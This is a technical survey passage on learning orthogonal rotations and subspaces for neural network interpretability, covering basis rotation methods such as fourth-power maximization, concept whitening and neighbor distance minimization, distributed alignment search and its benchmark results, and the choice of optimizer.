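The update's share of the computation is largest when the loss uses only stored activations, because no model passes are needed. Rotating 800 stored activations and computing the gradient takes about 54 billion operations. A POGO update takes ten times as many, and the exponential with its gradient takes about 230 times as many. The rotation and gradient computation would match the POGO update at a batch of about 8,000 activations, and the exponential with its gradient at about 184,000.

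Quantization researchers have learned full rotations with both constrained optimizers and unconstrained parametrizations. *SpinQuant* (2024) trains rotations through a frozen language model for 100 steps with the Cayley method of Li and colleagues. It reports that each iteration takes about twice as long as with plain gradient descent, though that figure may refer to the optimizer alone. Shao and colleagues instead store activations and train an unconstrained square matrix, which any optimizer can update, and use the Q factor of its QR decomposition as the rotation. For a 70-billion-parameter model, this took 47 times less GPU time and ten times less memory than existing methods that train through the model. It ran in about three hours on a single RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. Most of the saving must come from not running the model during training, because replacing Cayley with QR accounts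 for a factor of only 1.4.

An interpretability loss that can use stored activations could save time in the same way. Once model passes are no longer needed, a faster update is worthwhile, but there is little evidence for the randomized methods with the largest claimed reductions. RSDM was slower than POGO in every benchmark it completed successfully, and Goyens and colleagues have reported only preliminary tests of sketched landing, on matrices no larger than 1000×900.

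## Rotating activations into an interpretable basis

Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so a model's activations can be hard to interpret in their original coordinates. Basis rotation methods look for an orthogonal matrix R such that each coordinate of Rh, or each block of coordinates, has one meaning, where h is the activation vector. The hard part is expressing "has one meaning" as a loss, and the choice of loss also limits which optimizers will work.

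### Why variance cannot choose the basis

PCA already gives a full rotation, but its axes depend only on how much the activations vary in each direction, which may be unrelated to meaning.

Whitening removes even this information. It multiplies the centred activations by a matrix W with WᵀW = Σ⁻¹, where Σ is their covariance, so the new covariance is I. Rotating the whitened data by R leaves the covariance unchanged, since RIRᵀ = I. The mean and covariance determine a Gaussian distribution, so whitened Gaussian data have the same distribution under every rotation, and no loss on the rotated data can be used to choose between bases.

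The preference for a particular basis has to come from non-Gaussian structure, such as sparsity or independence. *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA* (Cunningham, 2026) restates the classical result that if the data are an invertible linear mixture of independent sources, at most one of them Gaussian, the sources are identifiable up to order and scale. After whitening, only a rotation remains to be found.

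Whitening the activations before rotating them makes the learned directions the rows of RW, which are generally not perpendicular in the original activation space. Undoing the change of basis after an edit therefore requires the inverse of RW, not its transpose. Rotating the raw activations avoids this, but assumes that the network's own features are perpendicular.

### Fourth powers, varimax and ICA

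The simplest objective that favours sparse coordinates is a sum of fourth powers:

max over R ∈ O(d) of Σₙ Σᵢ (Rhₙ)ᵢ⁴

Suppose the activations are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), all equally likely. Each coordinate has variance ½ under any rotation. But after a rotation by θ, the fourth powers of each activation's coordinates sum to cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ, which is 1 at 0° and ½ at 45°. Maximizing this sum therefore selects the sparse axes.

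Varimax, a criterion from factor analysis, maximizes the variance of the squared entries in each coordinate. For whitened data, the mean square of every coordinate is 1 under any rotation, so varimax and fourth-power maximization have the same solution. A common form of ICA uses kurtosis, E[z⁴] − 3E[z²]², whose second term is also constant for whitened data. But ICA can select coordinates with either very high or very low kurtosis, whereas maximizing fourth powers finds only coordinates that are spikier than a Gaussian.

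That difference can matter when, for example, two independent features are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The sum of their fourth powers is 2 on the true axes but averages 4 after a 45° rotation, so maximizing it returns the most thoroughly mixed basis. The objective suits features that are usually absent, but it could mix balanced binary ones.

Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Complete Dictionary Learning via ℓ⁴-Norm Maximization over the Orthogonal Group*, solve the problem with a step that needs no learning rate. With the activations as the columns of H, each iteration

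1. computes RH,
2. cubes every entry,
3. multiplies the result by Hᵀ and replaces R with the polar factor of the product.

The product in step 3 is a quarter of the gradient. Because the objective is convex in R, it never falls below its linear approximation at the current point. The polar factor maximizes that approximation, as in the Procrustes problem, so an iteration never lowers the objective.

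In two dimensions, with unlimited data and features that are each active 10% of the time, an initial error of 30° shrinks to 13.6°, then 2.2°, then 0.2° over three iterations. Zhai and colleagues prove even faster, cubic convergence near the solution for an idealized objective that uses the true basis in place of data. They prove global convergence only in two dimensions, though their simulations suggest it holds more widely.

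The recovery guarantee assumes exactly as many features as dimensions and on the order of d² log d samples. Ignoring constants and the factors for sparsity and accuracy, that is about 4 million activations for d = 768 and 140 million for d = 4096. The experiments used simulated data and images, so the method's performance on language model activations is unknown.

### Sparse concept detectors in image classifiers

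*Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas, 2023) applies a sparsity loss to the last spatial layer of image classifiers, treating the activation at each image position as a data point. Each axis w has a detector, σ((wᵀh − b)/M), where σ is the sigmoid function and the threshold b and margin M are learned. The method rescales the detector outputs at each position to sum to 1 and uses their entropy as the main loss. Low entropy means only a few detectors respond.

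The entropy term alone would not penalize a basis in which every detector is almost off, because the rescaling hides how weak the responses are. A second term therefore penalizes a low maximum response, a third penalizes detectors that rarely respond, and a fourth favours a wide margin. Doumanoglou and colleagues keep the basis orthogonal with Lezcano-Casado's trivializations and train it with Adam for 300 epochs at a learning rate of 0.001, starting from the neuron axes.

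A basis scored higher when its detectors overlapped more with labelled image regions. In two classifiers with 512 channels, ResNet18 and VGG16, the learned axes had a higher total overlap than the neurons. In ResNet18, the learned axes also matched more distinct concepts. Without the loss term that penalizes inactive detectors, total overlap fell below that of the neurons.

The argument for orthogonality depends on how concepts co-occur. If "car" and "red" are independent, detectors at an acute angle would tend to classify cars as red. Mutually exclusive concepts might be better represented at more than 90°, but 64 vectors can't all be more than 90.9° apart, so making them perpendicular loses little. Doumanoglou and colleagues acknowledge an exception for positively correlated concepts, such as a car and its wheels.

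As further support, they trained 660 detectors on labelled concepts without a constraint and found mean angles between them of 85.7° and 88.2° in the two networks. This is weak evidence, because random directions in 512 dimensions would average 90° with a standard deviation of about 2.5°. The trained detectors were therefore less perpendicular on average than random directions, and the closest pair was only 45.5° apart.

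Doumanoglou, Zarpalas and Driessens followed this with another concept basis method in 2024. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) works with pairs of directions, one for encoding a concept and one for decoding it. The two directions coincide when the basis is orthonormal but generally differ otherwise.

### Concept Whitening

Concept labels, when available, can be used to choose the rotation directly. In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) replace a normalization layer in an image classifier with a layer that whitens the activations and then multiplies them by Qᵀ, where Q is orthogonal. They choose Q so that examples of concept j have a large average value on axis j. They train the network with Q fixed, pausing after every 20 batches to update Q with Wen and Yin's Cayley step, using a line search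 to set the step size. They say that a fixed learning rate did not work well in their setting, but give no numbers.

After one extra epoch of training, scene recognition accuracy was within 0.6 percentage points of the original in all four networks tested. Concepts were also better separated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.05 between examples of different concepts, compared with about 0.74 in a standard network. But rotation doesn't change cosines, so whitening and retraining must account for most or all of that improvement. The images with the highest values on each axis are better evidence of the rotation's effect. At a late layer they showed the assigned concept, while at an early layer the "airplane" axis mostly picked out white or grey objects on blue backgrounds.

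The basic version of Chen and colleagues' alignment problem has a direct solution, although they describe the problem as intractable. If the columns of M are the mean whitened activations of each concept and X is the first k columns of Q, the objective is tr(XᵀM). For fixed activations, the best X is the polar factor of M, which can be computed with one SVD. The remaining columns of Q can be any that keep it orthogonal.

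The version they ran max-pools each axis's values across the image before averaging. This makes the objective nonlinear but still convex in Q, so repeatedly taking the polar factor of the gradient would improve it on a fixed batch without a line search. Later applications still use the Cayley update, including *Concept-Attention Whitening for Interpretable Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2024) and *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds* (2025).

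### Neighbor distance minimization

Huang and Hahn look for meaningful blocks of coordinates instead of single axes, and need no labels. Their method, neighbor distance minimization (NDM), splits Rh into S blocks and minimizes

(1/N) Σₛ Σₙ ‖(Rhₙ)ₛ − (Rhₙ*)ₛ‖

where (Rhₙ)ₛ is block s of the n-th rotated activation and n* is its nearest neighbour within that block. The same activation can have a different neighbour in every block.

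To see why this separates features, suppose three features lie in the xy-plane and two along the z-axis, and each activation combines one feature from each group. The activations fall on three lines when projected onto the xy-plane and have close neighbours there, but they spread out when projected onto the xz-plane, where neighbours are further apart. A looser argument comes from information theory. The average log distance to the nearest neighbour estimates a block's entropy. Rotation does not change the entropy of the whole activation, so lowering the sum of the blocks' entropies lowers the statistical dependence between blocks. Taking logarithms in the loss did not help in practice.

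Gradient descent cannot optimize the block sizes in this loss, so NDM starts with small equal blocks and merges them. At regular intervals, it estimates the mutual information between each pair of blocks, which measures how much information one gives about the other, and divides this by their combined dimension. It merges the pairs with the highest values above a threshold, clears the optimizer's state and continues training. It stops when no pair exceeds the threshold. Boundless DAS, a supervised method, learns the size of its subspace by gradient descent.

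R starts at the identity, a PyTorch parametrization keeps it orthogonal, and Adam optimizes it. For GPT-2 Small, Huang and Hahn used initial blocks of 32 dimensions, a batch size of 128, a learning rate of 0.0003 and up to 409,600 candidate neighbours.

The first test used the toy model with 40 features in 12 dimensions, where the right answer is known. NDM started with six two-dimensional blocks and ended with two six-dimensional blocks, each containing one feature group almost perfectly.

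Gradient descent alone often left R stuck with one block mixing both groups, and neither longer training nor different Adam settings seemed to help. To fix this, Huang and Hahn picked two blocks with high loss and shared information every 3,000 steps and mixed them with a random rotation. This worked less well in larger toy models, where the final blocks were imperfect. The failure was one of optimization, because the loss ranked the solutions correctly. In one run, it was 0.011 while a block was mixed and 0.004 once the groups had separated.

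**GPT-2 Small.** The language model tests relied on earlier work that had traced how GPT-2 Small solves two tasks. It completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" in one, and a phrase such as "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year in the other. For each known piece of information, Huang and Hahn replaced one block at a time with its value from an altered prompt and measured the change in output. A Gini coefficient summarized how concentrated the effect was, from 0 if it was equal in all blocks to nearly 1 if it was all in one. The table averages the raw score, a version adjusted for block dimension and a version adjusted for block variance.

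| Information and layer | Random rotation | PCA | Sparse feature clusters | NDM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Previous token, layer 4 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Subject's position, layer 6 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Subject's position, layer 8 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Subject's name, layer 8 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Starting year, layer 9 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
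| Average | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.71 |

The sparse feature clusters come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large dictionary of rarely active features. The neurons' own axes also averaged 0.21.

NDM's score of 0.71 somewhat overstates its performance, because it comes from the best of 24 settings, chosen on these same five tests. The median setting scored 0.63, and 22 of the 24 beat the best clustering result, which was also the best of several. The choice of text mattered about as much as the settings. Using activations from OpenWebText instead of the more varied MiniPile lowered the best score to 0.61. Huang and Hahn report no repeated runs with different random seeds.

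Many of the blocks held recognizable information. In layer 4, separate blocks held the previous token, the position in the text and the topic. Swapping the previous-token block changed the output by 3.60 on the relevant test, compared with 0.03 for the next most influential block. Two of the 11 blocks had no clear interpretation.

Huang and Hahn also tested two larger models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, on prompts that contradict what the model has learned, such as a statement that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature. The model can then either copy "Literature" or recall "Physics". In Qwen, replacing one 256-dimensional block with its value from a prompt about an invented person made the model always copy. Disrupting the contextual information in the same block hardly changed how often the model recalled the true answer. A different, 64-dimensional block affected only copying. Blocks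 from the simpler bases mostly affected both copying and recall. These results suggest that copying and recall use separate subspaces, but they could not be checked against known mechanisms because nobody had traced them in these models.

### More features than dimensions

Superposition is a serious objection to methods that interpret single coordinates, such as fourth-power maximization and the concept detectors of Doumanoglou and colleagues. If a d-dimensional activation space represents more than d features, no rotation can give each feature its own axis. Doumanoglou and colleagues suggest an approximately orthogonal basis with more than d vectors as future work.

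The objection is weaker for blocks. Features can overlap inside perpendicular blocks, as in Huang and Hahn's toy model, and this causes little confusion if only one feature per block is active at a time. Huang and Hahn argue that such exclusive groups are common; for example, if the previous token is "the", it cannot be any other word. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) similarly predicts that conditionally independent factors should occupy perpendicular subspaces. It tests this by measuring the overlap between subspaces and checking whether their effective dimensions add up to the effective dimension of their union.

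How well this reply works depends on the data and the number of dimensions available. In Huang and Hahn's toy models, the groups were less perpendicular when each group was inactive 75% of the time, because features from different groups then rarely interfered. With four groups in only ten dimensions, two overlapped. Even after dividing GPT-2's 768 dimensions into 11 blocks, most blocks have dozens of dimensions, and someone still has to work out what the directions inside each block mean.

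### Which optimizer fits

Training NDM on stored activations took about two hours on one H100 GPU for a single layer of GPT-2 Small and eight hours for a layer of either larger model. Rotating candidate neighbours takes most of the arithmetic. By the operation counts given earlier, and assuming one exponential per step, PyTorch's exponential parameterization accounts for about 13% of the operations at d = 768, 24% at d = 1536 and 47% at d = 4096. Replacing it with Landing or POGO would save little on small models but could nearly halve the arithmetic at d = 4096.

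Polar steps are the natural choice for fourth-power maximization and concept alignment because they need no learning rate. Their guarantee of progress does not carry over directly to NDM, because NDM minimizes its loss. A variant of NDM with squared distances could restore the guarantee. With neighbours held fixed, its loss is quadratic in R. Since ‖R‖² is constant, minimizing this loss is equivalent to maximizing c‖R‖² minus the loss, which is convex for large enough c. Neither polar steps nor neighbour updates would then raise the loss. Huang and Hahn found no benefit from squared distances in the toy model, but they only tried them with Adam.

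NDM's gradient jumps whenever a nearest neighbour changes, which violates the assumptions behind the convergence rates given earlier. These jumps are fairly harmless because the loss has a ridge where two neighbours tie, so the optimizer won't settle there. Penalties on absolute values are harder to optimize because their minima tend to lie at the kinks, where some coordinates are exactly zero. Gradient descent with a fixed learning rate then keeps stepping back and forth across the solution. A smooth substitute, such as fourth powers or entropy, avoids this.

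Local minima are a bigger concern, and running the optimization from several random starts helps guard against them. For methods that interpret single coordinates, one measure of agreement between two solutions R₁ and R₂ is the sum of the fourth powers of all entries of R₁R₂ᵀ, divided by d. It equals 1 only if the two bases match up to order and sign, and is about 3/d for unrelated rotations. For methods that interpret blocks of coordinates, the principal angles between the subspaces are a better comparison.

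None of these studies varied only the optimizer. Huang and Hahn varied the number of candidate neighbours, the merging rule, the distance measure and the text, but always kept R orthogonal in the same way. Their toy models would be a good place to start comparing optimizers, since the models need little compute, the correct blocks are known, and the existing optimizer often fails to find those blocks.

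## Finding a subspace that carries one variable

In distributed alignment search (DAS), a researcher names a variable that the network might compute, then uses gradient descent to look for a subspace whose contents act like that variable. With the basis rotation methods, researchers instead look for structure first and interpret it afterwards.

### How the search works

Suppose the hypothesis is that a network computes a certain true-or-false variable on the way to its answer. Each training step then goes as follows:

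1. Draw two inputs, a base and a source. Work out what the answer to the base would be if the variable had its source value.
2. Run the network on both inputs and record the hidden states h_b and h_s at one layer and position.
3. Replace h_b with h_b + XXᵀ(h_s − h_b) and run the remaining layers.
4. Compare the output with the answer from step 1, and backpropagate the loss to X. The network's own weights stay fixed.

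The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the idea with a network that computes "p and q" for inputs of 0 or 1. Its hidden state is p·(0.940, 0.342) + q·(−0.342, 0.940), and it outputs "true" when the two coordinates sum to more than 1.8. With p = 0, q = 1 as the base input and p = 1, q = 1 as the source, the hidden states are (−0.342, 0.940) and (0.598, 1.282). Giving the base the source's value of p should change the output to "true". Replacing only the first neuron's value with the source's gives (0.598, 0.940), which sums to 1.54, so the output stays "false". Replacing the component along x = (0.940, 0.342) instead gives (0.598, 1.282), which sums to 1.88, so the output becomes "true". The network represents p separately from q along x, which is 20° away from the first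 neuron's axis.

The same thing happened in trained networks. One network had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. DAS reached an accuracy of 1.00 for the hypothesis that the network first computes equality within each pair, whereas the best group of neurons from a brute-force search reached 0.60. In a BERT model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another, DAS also reached 1.00 for a variable recording whether one word entails another (as "taxi" entails "car").

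A perfect score does not establish what the subspace represents. Geiger and colleagues searched again inside the BERT subspace and found a smaller one that carried the identity of a single word, with 0.98 accuracy. The supposed entailment variable was therefore closer to a record of the two words. The same check on the equality network scored 0.51, about chance, so that network seems to have represented equality itself.

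### What the gradient depends on

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the edited hidden state, and let δ = h_s − h_b. The gradient with respect to X is

G = (gδᵀ + δgᵀ)X

The matrix in brackets is symmetric, so XᵀG is symmetric too. The Riemannian gradient therefore has no component that rotates the columns of X within their span, and it equals (I − XXᵀ)G. The same is true of any loss that depends only on the projector XXᵀ.

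The formula also suggests a way to initialize X. If g is evaluated at the unedited h_b, the loss after a small edit is approximately

L(h_b) + ½ tr(Xᵀ(gδᵀ + δgᵀ)X)

This is linear in the projector, so it can be solved directly by averaging gδᵀ + δgᵀ over the training pairs and taking the eigenvectors with the k most negative eigenvalues. Computing the average requires one backward pass per pair. The approximation may be poor for large swaps, but it uses information about the output that PCA ignores.

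With two variables, the researcher needs two perpendicular subspaces, and the loss depends on both projectors, so the right search space is a flag manifold. Geiger and colleagues assigned 256 of BERT's 768 dimensions to entailment and 256 to negation, and left the other 256 unassigned. A full rotation has 294,528 degrees of freedom, but 97,920 of them only rotate coordinates within one of these three blocks and leave the loss unchanged.

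### Implementations

Geiger and colleagues trained a full square matrix with PyTorch's built-in orthogonal parametrization. They do not say which map they used, so it was presumably the default, the matrix exponential. They note that the starting matrix affects which local optimum the search finds, and they report the best of three random seeds.

**Boundless DAS** learns the size of the subspace along with the rotation. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied it to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to follow instructions. They trained a 4096×4096 rotation R and gave its i-th coordinate the weight

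mᵢ = σ((i − b₁)/β) · σ((b₂ − i)/β)

where σ is the sigmoid function and b₁ and b₂ are learned boundaries. Coordinates well inside the boundaries have weights near 1, those well outside have weights near 0, and the temperature β controls how gradual the change is. The edit becomes h_b + RᵀMR(h_s − h_b), with the weights on the diagonal of M. Training lowers β, and at the end each weight becomes exactly 0 or 1.

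In ordinary DAS, the edit does not depend on which orthonormal basis is chosen for the subspace. Partial weights remove this invariance near the boundaries, because rotating two coordinates with different weights into each other changes the edit. The invariance returns as β approaches zero. For β above zero, RᵀMR is a symmetric matrix with eigenvalues between 0 and 1, so Boundless DAS resembles the Fantope relaxation in R-LACE, but without the fixed trace.

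The task was to say whether a price lay between two bounds, and Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues tested four hypotheses about how it did this. The hypotheses that Alpaca checks the price against one bound, or against each bound separately, reached an accuracy of 0.85 or more. The hypotheses that it uses the midpoint of the range, or stores the range as a single variable, peaked at about 0.72, compared with about 0.60 for a random rotation.

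**Learning only k columns** avoids the full matrix when the researcher chooses the subspace size in advance. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, write the edit as

(I − WᵀW)h_b + WᵀWh_s

where the k rows of W are orthonormal. With W = Xᵀ, this is the same swap as before. They used pyvene, a library for intervening on PyTorch models, but do not state which map kept the rows orthonormal. PyTorch's default for such a matrix would be Householder reflections.

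They tried k = 32, 128, 512 and 2048 in a 4096-dimensional space, and 512 or 2048 usually worked best. At these sizes, the difference in dimension between the Stiefel and Grassmann manifolds is no longer negligible. For k = 2048, the Stiefel manifold has about 6.3 million dimensions, and about a third of those dimensions only rotate the basis within the subspace.

The constraint also seems to take more time than its arithmetic should require. On one RTX A6000 GPU, training 128 directions took about 50 seconds per 1,000 examples. Learning a mask over individual neurons, which needs no orthogonality constraint, took about 35 seconds. If the constraint explains the whole difference, it accounts for 30% of the training time, although one QR-based update of this size needs only about half a billion operations. Slow library routines are a likely cause, and an update that uses only matrix products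 might be faster.

**More general linear maps** drop the orthogonality constraint. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied small networks trained to output as many tokens as they had just seen. Full orthogonal rotations aligned some of these networks closely with a simple counting algorithm but failed on others, so Grant and colleagues extended DAS to non-orthogonal linear maps. Replacing R with an invertible map A makes the projector oblique, which means it depends on both the directions it replaces and those it leaves alone. This doubles the number of free dimensions to 2k(d−k), so the search can fit more networks but also has more ways to fit one by accident.

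### Results on RAVEL

RAVEL tests whether a method can change one attribute of an entity without changing the others. Replacing the "continent" subspace of Paris with that of Tokyo should make the model place Paris in Asia but still answer that people there speak French. The score averages the share of swaps that change the intended attribute and the share that leave another attribute unchanged. Huang and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations.

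| Method | New entities | New prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swap the whole hidden state | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| R-LACE | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Mask over neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Mask over neurons, multi-task loss | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS, multi-task loss (MDAS) | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The table lacks a needed baseline, the score of an edit that has no effect. Such an edit would never change the intended attribute but would leave the others unchanged. Since Llama answered about 95% of the unedited prompts correctly, this edit would score about 48. The sparse autoencoder therefore did little better than no edit, and PCA did worse.

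The choice of loss had a large effect in Huang and colleagues' comparison of R-LACE, DAS and MDAS. All three methods produce an orthonormal basis for a subspace, and the comparison used the same four subspace sizes for each. R-LACE searches for directions that a linear classifier can use, DAS searches for directions that change the output, and MDAS adds a penalty to DAS for changing other attributes. DAS and MDAS differ only in this penalty, which raised the score by 3.6 points on new entities and 8.3 on new prompts.

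For cities, the extra penalty left 90% of other attributes unchanged, up from 51%, but lowered the success rate on the intended attribute from 73% to 57%. Every supervised method still had trouble separating some pairs of attributes, such as a city's country and language or its latitude and longitude. Since the methods used different losses and search procedures, the difficulty probably comes from the model or the data rather than the optimizer.

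### Results on MIB

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) ran a wider comparison in *MIB*, using pyvene and again learning only k vectors. The table gives some of the results as mean accuracy over layers and test sets. A trained mask selected which neurons, principal components or sparse autoencoder features to swap.

| Model and variable | DAS | Neurons | PCA | Sparse autoencoder | Whole state |
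| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, position of correct option (simple questions) | 77 | 66 | 53 | 58 | 46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, position of correct option (science questions) | 74 | 69 | 72 | 55 | 47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, continent of a city | 75 | 68 | 62 | 64 | 53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, country of a city | 58 | 53 | 48 | 50 | 47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, carried digit in addition | 54 | 47 | 37 | 38 | 35 |
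| Gemma 2 2B, position of correct option (simple questions) | 77 | 63 | 52 | 51 | 44 |
| Gemma 2 2B, carried digit in addition | 31 | 33 | 32 | 32 | 29 |

DAS had the best average in 19 of the 20 combinations of model, task and variable. In GPT-2 Small, where the measure was squared error, DAS led narrowly on one variable (2.20 against 2.22 for neurons) and by more on the other (2.08 against 2.33 for PCA).

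DAS leads less consistently when each method is compared at its best layer. For the answer token in science questions, Gemma scored 94 with DAS, 99 with masked neurons and 100 with swapping the whole hidden state. That variable is easy to move at the last layer, where the hidden state determines the next token. DAS is more useful for variables that share a hidden state with other information, such as the position of the correct option.

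DAS also has an advantage in training because it learns its directions from the hypothesized variable, whereas PCA and sparse autoencoders fix theirs beforehand and use the variable only to choose among them. Mueller and colleagues therefore treat DAS as an upper reference point for unsupervised methods. They did not search hyperparameters exhaustively and used a learning rate of 0.01 for all but one task, so careful tuning might change some of the smaller gaps.

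### HyperDAS: a different subspace for each input

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, train a second network that reads a description such as "the country of a city", along with the target model's hidden states. It chooses which tokens to edit and outputs a vector v, which turns a fixed subspace by a Householder reflection. If the columns of X₀ are a basis of the fixed subspace, the new basis is

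X = (I − 2vvᵀ/‖v‖²)X₀

The columns stay orthonormal, with no factorization for each input.

A single reflection changes at most one dimension of a k-dimensional subspace, because it leaves every vector perpendicular to v unchanged and at least k − 1 of the subspace's dimensions are perpendicular to v. Sun and colleagues used k = 128, so each new subspace shares at least 127 dimensions with the fixed one, and the subspaces for two different attributes share at least 126. The remaining direction can turn by up to 90°, but a random v in 4096 dimensions would turn it by only about 20°.

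Sun and colleagues trained a separate HyperDAS for each type of entity in RAVEL, using Llama 3 8B. HyperDAS averaged 84.7 and MDAS 76.0, but HyperDAS needed about 2.4 times as much computation. Much of the gain may come from the choice of tokens, since the subspace can vary so little. MDAS always edited the last token of the entity's name, while HyperDAS selected several tokens 53% of the time. A HyperDAS variant that had to choose tokens symmetrically in the base and source texts averaged only 76.9, mainly because it did badly on verbs. An ablation with one fixed subspace and learned token choices would separate the effect of token choice from that of varying the subspace.

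With a product of m reflections, the subspace could differ from the fixed one in up to m dimensions.

### Causal abstraction as a Stiefel problem

DAS tests a proposed variable by intervening on a network. *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle* (D'Acunto, Zennaro et al., 2025) addresses a related problem without interventions. It uses observations from a detailed causal model and a coarser one of the same system, such as models of brain regions and of brain lobes, to look for a linear map between the two.

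If V maps the coarse variables into the detailed space and Vᵀ maps them back, the round trip should recover the coarse variables exactly. That requires VᵀV = I, so V lies on the Stiefel manifold. For Gaussian data with mean zero, D'Acunto and colleagues minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between two distributions. Up to a constant, it is

tr((VᵀΣ_ℓV)⁻¹Σ_h) + log det(VᵀΣ_ℓV)

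where Σ_ℓ is the covariance of the detailed variables and Σ_h that of the coarse ones. Unlike the DAS loss, this generally changes when V is replaced by VQ, because each column corresponds to a particular coarse variable. It does not change when V is replaced by −V.

The covariances may not be enough to identify V. Suppose two detailed variables are uncorrelated with variances 3 and 1, and the single coarse variable has variance 2. A unit vector v fits perfectly if 3v₁² + v₂² = 2, which has four solutions, (±0.71, ±0.71). Using a better optimizer doesn't resolve this ambiguity. D'Acunto and colleagues therefore use prior knowledge of which detailed variables belong to which coarse one. If that knowledge is complete, each row of V has at most one nonzero entry, so the columns are automatically perpendicular and only their lengths still need a constraint.

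They propose three algorithms and test them on synthetic and brain data:

- **LinSEPAL-ADMM** keeps two copies of V, one for the smooth part of a non-smooth objective and one for the rest, and gradually forces them to agree.
- **LinSEPAL-PG** is a proximal gradient method. It accounts for the non-smooth term when choosing each tangent step, then retracts.
- **CLinSEPAL** solves a smooth version of the problem. It moves the orthogonality constraint to a separate copy of V and replaces the objective with a series of convex approximations.

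LinSEPAL-ADMM and LinSEPAL-PG solve the same formulation, so a difference between their results can reflect the optimizer. CLinSEPAL has a different objective, which may also contribute to any difference between its results and theirs. Both comparisons use covariance matrices, so they are little evidence about how the optimizers would perform on a loss computed through a language model.

### When a swap works for the wrong reason

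Makelov, Lange and Nanda objected to DAS in 2023 that a swap can change the output through a route the network does not normally use. For example, a component might have hidden state (a, b), where on ordinary inputs a is +1 or −1 according to the variable and b is always zero. Later layers ignore a but respond to b. The network actually computes the variable elsewhere.

Now we swap the component along x = (1, 1)/√2 from a source with a = +1 into a base with a = −1. The states differ by (2, 0), which projects onto x as (1, 1), so the edited state is (0, 1). The swap changes b from 0 to 1 and can therefore change the output, although swapping a alone or the whole state would have no effect. The subspace appears to carry the variable only because it combines an inactive direction with one that correlates with the variable.

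Zhengxuan Wu and other developers of DAS replied that this definition of an illusion is too broad because it can also cover intuitively correct explanations. When a network spreads a variable over many neurons, later layers may read only some of them, so part of a genuine direction can also have no effect on the output. They attributed the examples found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their subspaces.

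Better optimization cannot settle the dispute. In the example, a swap along (cos θ, sin θ) sets b to 2 sin θ cos θ, which is largest at θ = 45°. If the loss decreases as b increases, the misleading direction is the global minimum, and a better optimizer would find it more reliably. Distinguishing the two cases requires evidence other than the loss.

One check is to swap the whole hidden state at the same place, using pairs of inputs that differ only in the variable. If the subspace swap changes the output and the full swap does not, the network probably does not use the hidden state at that place for the variable. If the inputs also differ in other ways, the comparison is harder to interpret, because the full swap also swaps unrelated information.

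A second check is to run DAS on a network that cannot have learned the variable. Geiger and colleagues tried this on randomly initialized networks with 16-dimensional inputs and chance-level performance. DAS could not raise the accuracy above chance when the hidden layers were small, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. They saw these results as reassurance that DAS cannot build new behaviour from random structure, but the wide-layer result also means that accuracy in a wide layer should be compared with a random-network baseline.

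DAS results also depend on the choice of input pairs. In the addition task, Mueller and colleagues used pairs such as 17 + 75 and 11 + 71, which differ in whether adding the units digits produces a carry. Replacing the first sum's carry with the second's should change its answer from 92 to 82. But 11 + 71 is also 82, so a subspace that stores the answer's tens digit would produce the same change. With these pairs, DAS seemed to find the carry in the middle layers of Llama, but it failed completely with randomly chosen pairs.

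Sun and colleagues found the same problem in HyperDAS. During training, its edits can be weighted mixtures of hidden states, and a penalty discourages it from pairing one source token with many base tokens. Without the penalty, HyperDAS copied one source token into most of the base text. With too strong a penalty, it blended many hidden states together. Both versions scored about 94% with weighted edits but failed when the test allowed only one-to-one pairs of source and base tokens. Sun and colleagues see a risk that such flexibility steers the model instead of interpreting it. LoReFT, a fine-tuning method, is a clearer case of steering because it writes a learned value into the subspace, not one taken from another input.

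### Where the optimizer does matter

A better optimizer is most useful when DAS fails. Wu and colleagues point out that a failed search may mean that the hypothesis is wrong or only that gradient descent missed a good subspace. Their rejection of two hypotheses about Alpaca depends partly on three random seeds having been enough to find a good subspace if one existed.

None of the results above isolates the effect of the optimizer or the parameterization. Huang and colleagues switched from a full rotation to k columns to save computation, but did not compare their accuracy. Geiger and colleagues and Wu and colleagues reported the best seed, which is reasonable for showing that a good subspace exists but does not show how often the search fails or whether successful runs find the same subspace.

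MIB would suit a direct comparison of Householder reflections, a QR retraction and POGO, because its tasks, input pairs and test sets are fixed. An experimenter could keep the loss and k the same, tune the learning rate separately for each method, and report the results for every seed. Variables on which DAS does poorly, such as the carried digit, would be the most informative, because an improvement there could overturn a negative result.

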